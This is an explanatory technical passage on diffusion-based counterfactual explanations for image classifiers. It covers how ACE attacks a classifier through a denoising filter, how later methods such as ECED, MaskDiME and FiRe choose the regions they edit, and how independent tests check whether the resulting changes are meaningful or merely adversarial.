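In latent searches such as PCG, a generator shapes much of the image before the classifier has any influence. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) starts with the attack instead. Its method, ACE, runs a standard attack on an ordinary classifier but puts a diffusion model between the image and the classifier to remove most noise-like changes. ACE doesn't change the classifier's weights or require a robust classifier.

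### Attacking through a filter

The filter, F, adds a moderate amount of random noise to an image and then uses the diffusion model to remove it. ACE looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

L(F(x′), t) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here L is small when the classifier gives the filtered image the target label t, and d is the l1 or l2 distance from the original. This is the usual weighted sum, except that the classifier takes F(x′) as input instead of x′.

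Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, up to a chosen level τ.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, in τ steps.
3. Run the classifier on the cleaned image and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the classifier and all τ denoising steps, and change the image slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Jeanneret and colleagues run 50 rounds of projected gradient descent with no perturbation budget. Backpropagating through hundreds of denoising steps would be impractical, so they use a coarser diffusion process with 25, 50 or 100 steps in total and set τ to 5. They chose this value of τ by checking that a filtered photograph still looked like the original and kept its label.

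### Why the same filter can defend or explain

This filter was already known as a defence. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to each input image and denoises it before classification. According to *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), the added noise masks the adversarial perturbation, and denoising then removes both.

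The noise alone is not enough, as the earlier linear example shows. Shifting 150,528 values by 1/255 each moved the classifier's lead by 5.9. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 times as large at each value, but its effects mostly cancel, so it typically moves the lead by only

0.01 × 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 0.39

The attack would therefore survive the noise, but the denoising removes it. The diffusion model estimates each pixel from its noisy surroundings and from what photographs usually look like, so it is unlikely to restore such a faint pattern. A redrawn ear, with 4,800 neighbouring values changed by 0.3, stands out from the noise and resembles things in the training photographs, so the model tends to keep it.

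ACE uses the filter's gradients to search for a change that gets through the filter, whereas a defender hopes that nobody can find a small one. In effect, the filter and the ordinary classifier together act as a robust classifier, and attacks on robust classifiers tend to produce visible features. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on the quality of the defence, because an invisible change that gets through is a successful attack but useless as an explanation.

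The filter weakens invisible changes but doesn't necessarily block them. Suppose it passes on 90 per cent of a change to a cat's ears but only 5 per cent of a change to a faint texture, and the "dog" score rises by 1 per unit of ear change and 4 per unit of texture change. Changing the texture is four times as effective as changing the ears without the filter, but changing the ears is 4.5 times as effective with it (0.9 against 0.2). If the score rose by 100 per unit of texture change instead of 4, changing the texture would be more effective even with the filter (5 against 0.9).

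More noise would make the filter stricter, but *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) notes that too much removes meaningful content from the image, while too little leaves the perturbation in place. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) considers any uniform level flawed because it damages normal pixels along with the attack, and applies stronger noise only to the pixels the classifier focuses on. ACE's low noise level preserves the person's face but makes adversarial patterns more likely to survive.

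### Keeping the rest of the picture fixed

Denoising can also change parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the prediction, such as a person's hairstyle when the target is a smile. ACE therefore has a second stage, which measures how much each pixel changed, scales the result so that the largest change is 1, and extends each large change over a 15-by-15-pixel square. Pixels above a threshold, usually 0.15, become the editable region. ACE then adds noise to the attacked image and denoises it again, replacing everything outside the region at every denoising step with an equally noisy version of the original. It borrows this technique from RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of pictures.

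The finished image is identical to the original outside the region, so if its label flips, the cause must lie inside the region. This rules out a faint change in the background flipping the label while a generator redraws the ears, but it doesn't rule out a faint pattern on the ears themselves. The region can also extend well beyond the strongly changed pixels, since a single one allows changes to 225 pixels, or 1.4 per cent of a 128 by 128 image.

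Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on celebrity faces (CelebA and the sharper CelebA-HQ), street scenes (BDD100k), and three pairs of ImageNet classes. The BDD100k classifier decides whether a car should drive forward or slow down. They compared ACE mainly with DiME, their earlier method, which uses the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising. The table gives FID for ACE with l1 distance. Split FID compares the altered images with photographs other than their originals.

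| Task | FID, ACE | FID, DiME | Split FID, ACE | Split FID, DiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 1.27 | 3.17 | 3.97 | 4.89 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 3.21 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| BDD100k | 1.02 | 7.94 | 6.25 | 11.40 |

Much of ACE's lead in ordinary FID comes from leaving most pixels unchanged, as Jeanneret and colleagues recognise, and the lead shrinks when the originals are excluded. On ImageNet, ACE flipped 47 to 85 per cent of predictions with l1 distance and 81 to 97 per cent with l2. The hardest pair was zebras and sorrel horses. Some zebras gained a stable-like background as well as a brown coat, which suggests that the classifier also uses context.

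The street scenes show that a visible change can still be adversarial. ACE changed the driving decision by painting traffic-light colours onto buildings. A driver would presumably ignore a red patch on a wall, so the new label is probably wrong. The picture is still useful because it suggests that the classifier responds to these colours wherever they appear, which is easy to test on other photographs.

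Replacing projected gradient descent with the Carlini-Wagner attack or plain gradient descent also produced visible changes, though these attacks took twice as many rounds. This suggests that the visible structure doesn't depend on the particular attack. Jeanneret and colleagues did not report running the same attack without the filter or at several noise levels, which would be more direct comparisons.

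### Whether the flips carry over to another network

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested ACE independently in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They argue that a realistic change can still exploit a local quirk of the classifier, as on-manifold adversarial examples do. To detect this, they trained a second network from different random weights to imitate the classifier, then checked whether the altered images also flipped the second network's label.

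They also used classifiers with known shortcuts. In one set of faces, a copyright tag in the corner was correlated with smiling. In a synthetic set called Square, the brightness of a small square was supposed to determine the label, but the brightness of the background was correlated with it, and the classifier learned to use the background. In tissue images from Camelyon17, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

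A faithful explanation should reveal such a shortcut. Bender and colleagues simulated a user who knows the right answers, sorts the altered images and retrains the classifier on them. The "gain" is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes, measured on test images without the planted correlation. If accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent, the gain is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The table gives ACE's results.

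| Task | Labels flipped | Flips that carry over | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 99.0% | 98.0% | not tested |
| Blond hair | 51.0% | 80.4% | not tested |
| Smile with copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| Smile with copyright tag, vision transformer | 59.0% | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Square | 3.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |

ACE does very well on smiles, the kind of task most papers in this area report results on. On the tissue images, about 70 per cent of its flips didn't transfer, so they probably depended on one network's particular weights. Its perfect score on Square covers only the 3.4 per cent of images it flipped.

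Bender and colleagues were also promoting their own method, SCE, which searches for changes using a smoothed imitation of the classifier. A test based on another imitation favours SCE, but this doesn't affect the comparison of ACE's results across tasks. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a change is meaningful, because ordinary adversarial examples often fool several networks. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a later benchmark from the same group, acknowledges this and gives the gain more weight. In its tests on Square, ACE produced a flip that carried over for only 1.2 per cent of images. ACE's gain averaged 38.8 per cent over four runs, but the standard deviation was just as large.

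SCE has a diffusion filter like ACE's, and removing it is the most direct test of what such a filter does. On Square, removing it cut the share of flips that carried over from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent and the gain from 93.4 to 32.8 per cent. When Bender and colleagues kept the filter but removed the smoothing, the search flipped only 2.0 per cent of labels. The filter thus kept out many adversarial changes, but without smoothing the search had little to guide it. Square images vary in only four ways, so these figures may not hold for photographs.

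### Choosing where to edit

ACE edits the regions where the attacked image changed most. Luu and colleagues object that the diffusion model may have altered those regions for reasons unrelated to the target class. Their method, ECED, chooses the region before editing. It uses ScoreCAM, a heatmap method that estimates which parts of an image support the current label, and keeps the pixels that score above 0.5. ECED then runs the attack in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and sets the gradient to zero outside the chosen region.

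This pruning is the step meant to prevent an adversarial result. Luu and colleagues reason that faint changes spread over the whole picture can flip the label before any change is visible. Excluding the background makes the search run more rounds and change the object more.

The linear example suggests that pruning alone could have a modest effect. Closing a lead of 4 takes a shift of about 0.7 brightness steps per value if all 150,528 values change. If only a fifth of them change, it takes about 3.4 steps per value, which is still hard to see. Pruning must therefore be combined with the diffusion model to produce visible features.

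Luu and colleagues also prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90 degrees from the full one, so a small enough step still raises the target's probability. For example, if the region contains 36 per cent of the gradient's squared length, the angle is about 53 degrees. Like DVCE's cone projection, this guarantees progress towards the target label, but it doesn't guarantee that the visible changes cause that progress.

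Luu and colleagues tested pruning on 100 images by comparing two region sizes. They measured the results with COUT, a score between −1 and 1. To compute it, a program copies the altered pixels into the original image, starting with those that changed most, and tracks the target label's probability minus the original label's. A score near 1 means that the largest changes flip the label almost immediately. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which shrinks the region, improved COUT from 0.79 to 0.84 but lowered the flip rate from 100 to 95 per cent. They report no run with the full gradient, so it's unclear whether pruning prevents adversarial results at all. The complete method does much better than ACE with l2 distance on zebras and sorrels. For a ResNet-50, its flip rate is 98.5 per cent against 81 per cent for ACE, and its COUT is 0.68 against −0.25.

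*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lets the region change during the search. It builds on DiME and is over 30 times as fast. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean image, computes the classifier's gradient on that estimate, and allows changes only at the 5 or 10 per cent of pixels where the gradient is largest. A second, smaller region limits which of those changes appear in the clean image shown to the classifier.

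*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise level fixed instead of lowering it step by step. A separate network predicts the clean image in one step, the classifier scores it, and the method adjusts the noisy image up to 15 times. Once a region becomes editable, it stays editable in the noisy image, so later steps don't undo a half-finished change. The search stops when the target class's probability reaches 85 per cent. FiRe is about three times as fast as MaskDiME.

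In both methods, the generative model is supposed to keep the image realistic, and the regions keep the changes from scattering. The table shows the results on the smile task as the researchers added these controls. The two methods used different versions of the face dataset, so their rows are not comparable with each other.

| Version | Labels flipped | FID | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME without a region | 100% | 15.94 | 0.96 |
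| MaskDiME with a fixed region | 99.7% | 4.21 | 0.70 |
| MaskDiME, complete | 100% | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| FiRe without a region | 95.2% | 19.13 | 0.88 |
| FiRe with MaskDiME's type of region | 93.7% | 9.41 | 0.71 |
| FiRe with its own regions | 99.9% | 3.97 | 0.68 |
| FiRe, complete | 99.9% | 1.98 | 0.62 |

The regions make the pictures cleaner, but these experiments don't test whether the changes are adversarial. COUT is more relevant to that question than FID, and both complete methods scored lower on it than their versions without a region. MaskDiME's score dropped to 0.70 with a fixed region and rose to 0.87 in the complete version, while FiRe's fell with each added control. Zeng and colleagues attribute part of FiRe's drop to early stopping, which accepts the first sufficient change instead of pushing the classifier further.

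Another weakness of choosing pixels by the size of the classifier's gradient is that it favours places where the classifier is sensitive, whether or not that sensitivity makes sense to people. An adversarial attack gains the most by changing those same pixels. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can put the region in the wrong place on ImageNet, and that there are no ground-truth counterfactuals to check the results against.

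### When the diffusion model restores the original

A filter that removes attacks may also remove the change that an explanation is supposed to show. Jeanneret and colleagues measured this for ACE by testing the image at different stages. The last column shows how well the changes in facial attributes match the correlations in the training data, and lower scores are better. All figures are for the smile task.

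| Version of the image | Labels flipped | Mismatch with data correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, before final filtering | 99.82% | 3.05 |
| Filtered with the coarse steps used in the attack | 99.97% | 1.68 |
| Filtered with all the diffusion steps | 93.37% | 1.56 |
| Complete ACE | 99.86% | 1.73 |

Filtering with all the steps lost about 6 per cent of the flips, and results for age were similar. Jeanneret and colleagues expected this, since they had optimised the images for the coarse filter. The loss also suggests that some changes depended on details of that filter, because a finer version undid them. The other 93 per cent passed a fairly demanding test, although a change can survive the filter without being visible.

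Lost flips are easy to detect by running the classifier on the finished picture, but it is harder to tell why an image failed to flip. ACE may fail on Square because the filter removes useful changes or because the search gets stuck where the classifier's output barely varies. Bender and colleagues favour the second explanation.

Zeng and colleagues varied the noise level directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. FiRe flipped 87.3 per cent of labels at 0.2 and 99.9 per cent at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but realism was best at 0.4. Labels were hardest to flip at 0.2, perhaps because 15 adjustments were too few when each could change so little. They should have been easiest to flip there if weak noise simply let invisible attacks through. Zeng and colleagues report no test of whether the flips at each level carried over to another network, which would have been more informative.

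*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* gives the clearest case of a generative model suppressing a change. It describes a diffusion model with a built-in classifier for named attributes. When the researchers tried to use it to add beards to photographs of women, only 1.3 per cent of the images got the new label, compared with 74.8 per cent for a version of DVCE that works in latent space. Bearded women are rare in the training photographs, so the model mostly kept the original features. The researchers consider this an advantage because the images stay plausible, but it is a drawback for an explanation, since a classifier may well respond to a beard on a woman's face and this model would almost never show it.

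### When the diffusion model adds features of its own

The opposite failure is harder to notice because the picture looks right and the label flips. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that realistic counterfactuals from generative models often don't reflect how the classifier makes decisions.

The last column of the ACE table shows a sign of this. One more filtering of the attacked image lowered the mismatch from 3.05 to 1.68, although that step did not use the classifier. Jeanneret and colleagues take this as evidence that the diffusion model captures how attributes depend on one another. If so, the model may adjust other parts of the face to suit the new smile, and a viewer could mistake those adjustments for features the classifier uses.

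The risk is greater in ECED, because Luu and colleagues give Stable Diffusion a text prompt that names the target class, such as "a photo of a cheetah". The prompt acts on only five denoising steps at a time, and the output of one round doesn't become the input of the next. But the prompt still influences the final picture and the gradients that pass through those steps. Spots on a cougar could therefore come from the prompt, the classifier or both.

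A simple control would keep the prompt and remove the classifier's gradient, or replace the classifier with a random network, as Väth and colleagues did for DVCE. The experiments on ACE, ECED, MaskDiME and FiRe include no such control. Luu and colleagues instead applied ScoreCAM to several finished images and found that it highlighted the altered features. This is weak evidence, because they had also used ScoreCAM to choose where the edits could go.

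COUT gives some protection, since a method scores badly if its largest changes have no effect on the label. But copying the altered pixels into the original image also copies any faint pattern drawn over the cheetah's spots. A high score therefore shows that the classifier responds to those pixels, but doesn't show whether it responds to the spots or to the pattern.

Planted shortcuts provide a better test because researchers know what the classifier has learned. Bender and colleagues found that ACE's pictures revealed some shortcuts partly and others hardly at all. Zeng and colleagues come closest to such a test for FiRe, using chest X-rays in which the target is an image without a pacemaker. FiRe flipped every label, and in the example pictures the device disappears while the surrounding anatomy stays much the same. However, they measured realism, closeness and label flips, but not how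 often the pacemaker disappeared.

Jeanneret and colleagues also tested two of ACE's suggestions on real photographs. Many faces that ACE altered from "young" to "old" had gained a frown, so they photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting. The classifier labelled the person young without the frown and old with it. ACE's pictures had also suggested that the smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up increased its confidence. These tests involve too few people to show how often such features matter. Repeating them with a few hundred people would show how much the classifier relies on these features, because no diffusion model drew the frown or the make-up.
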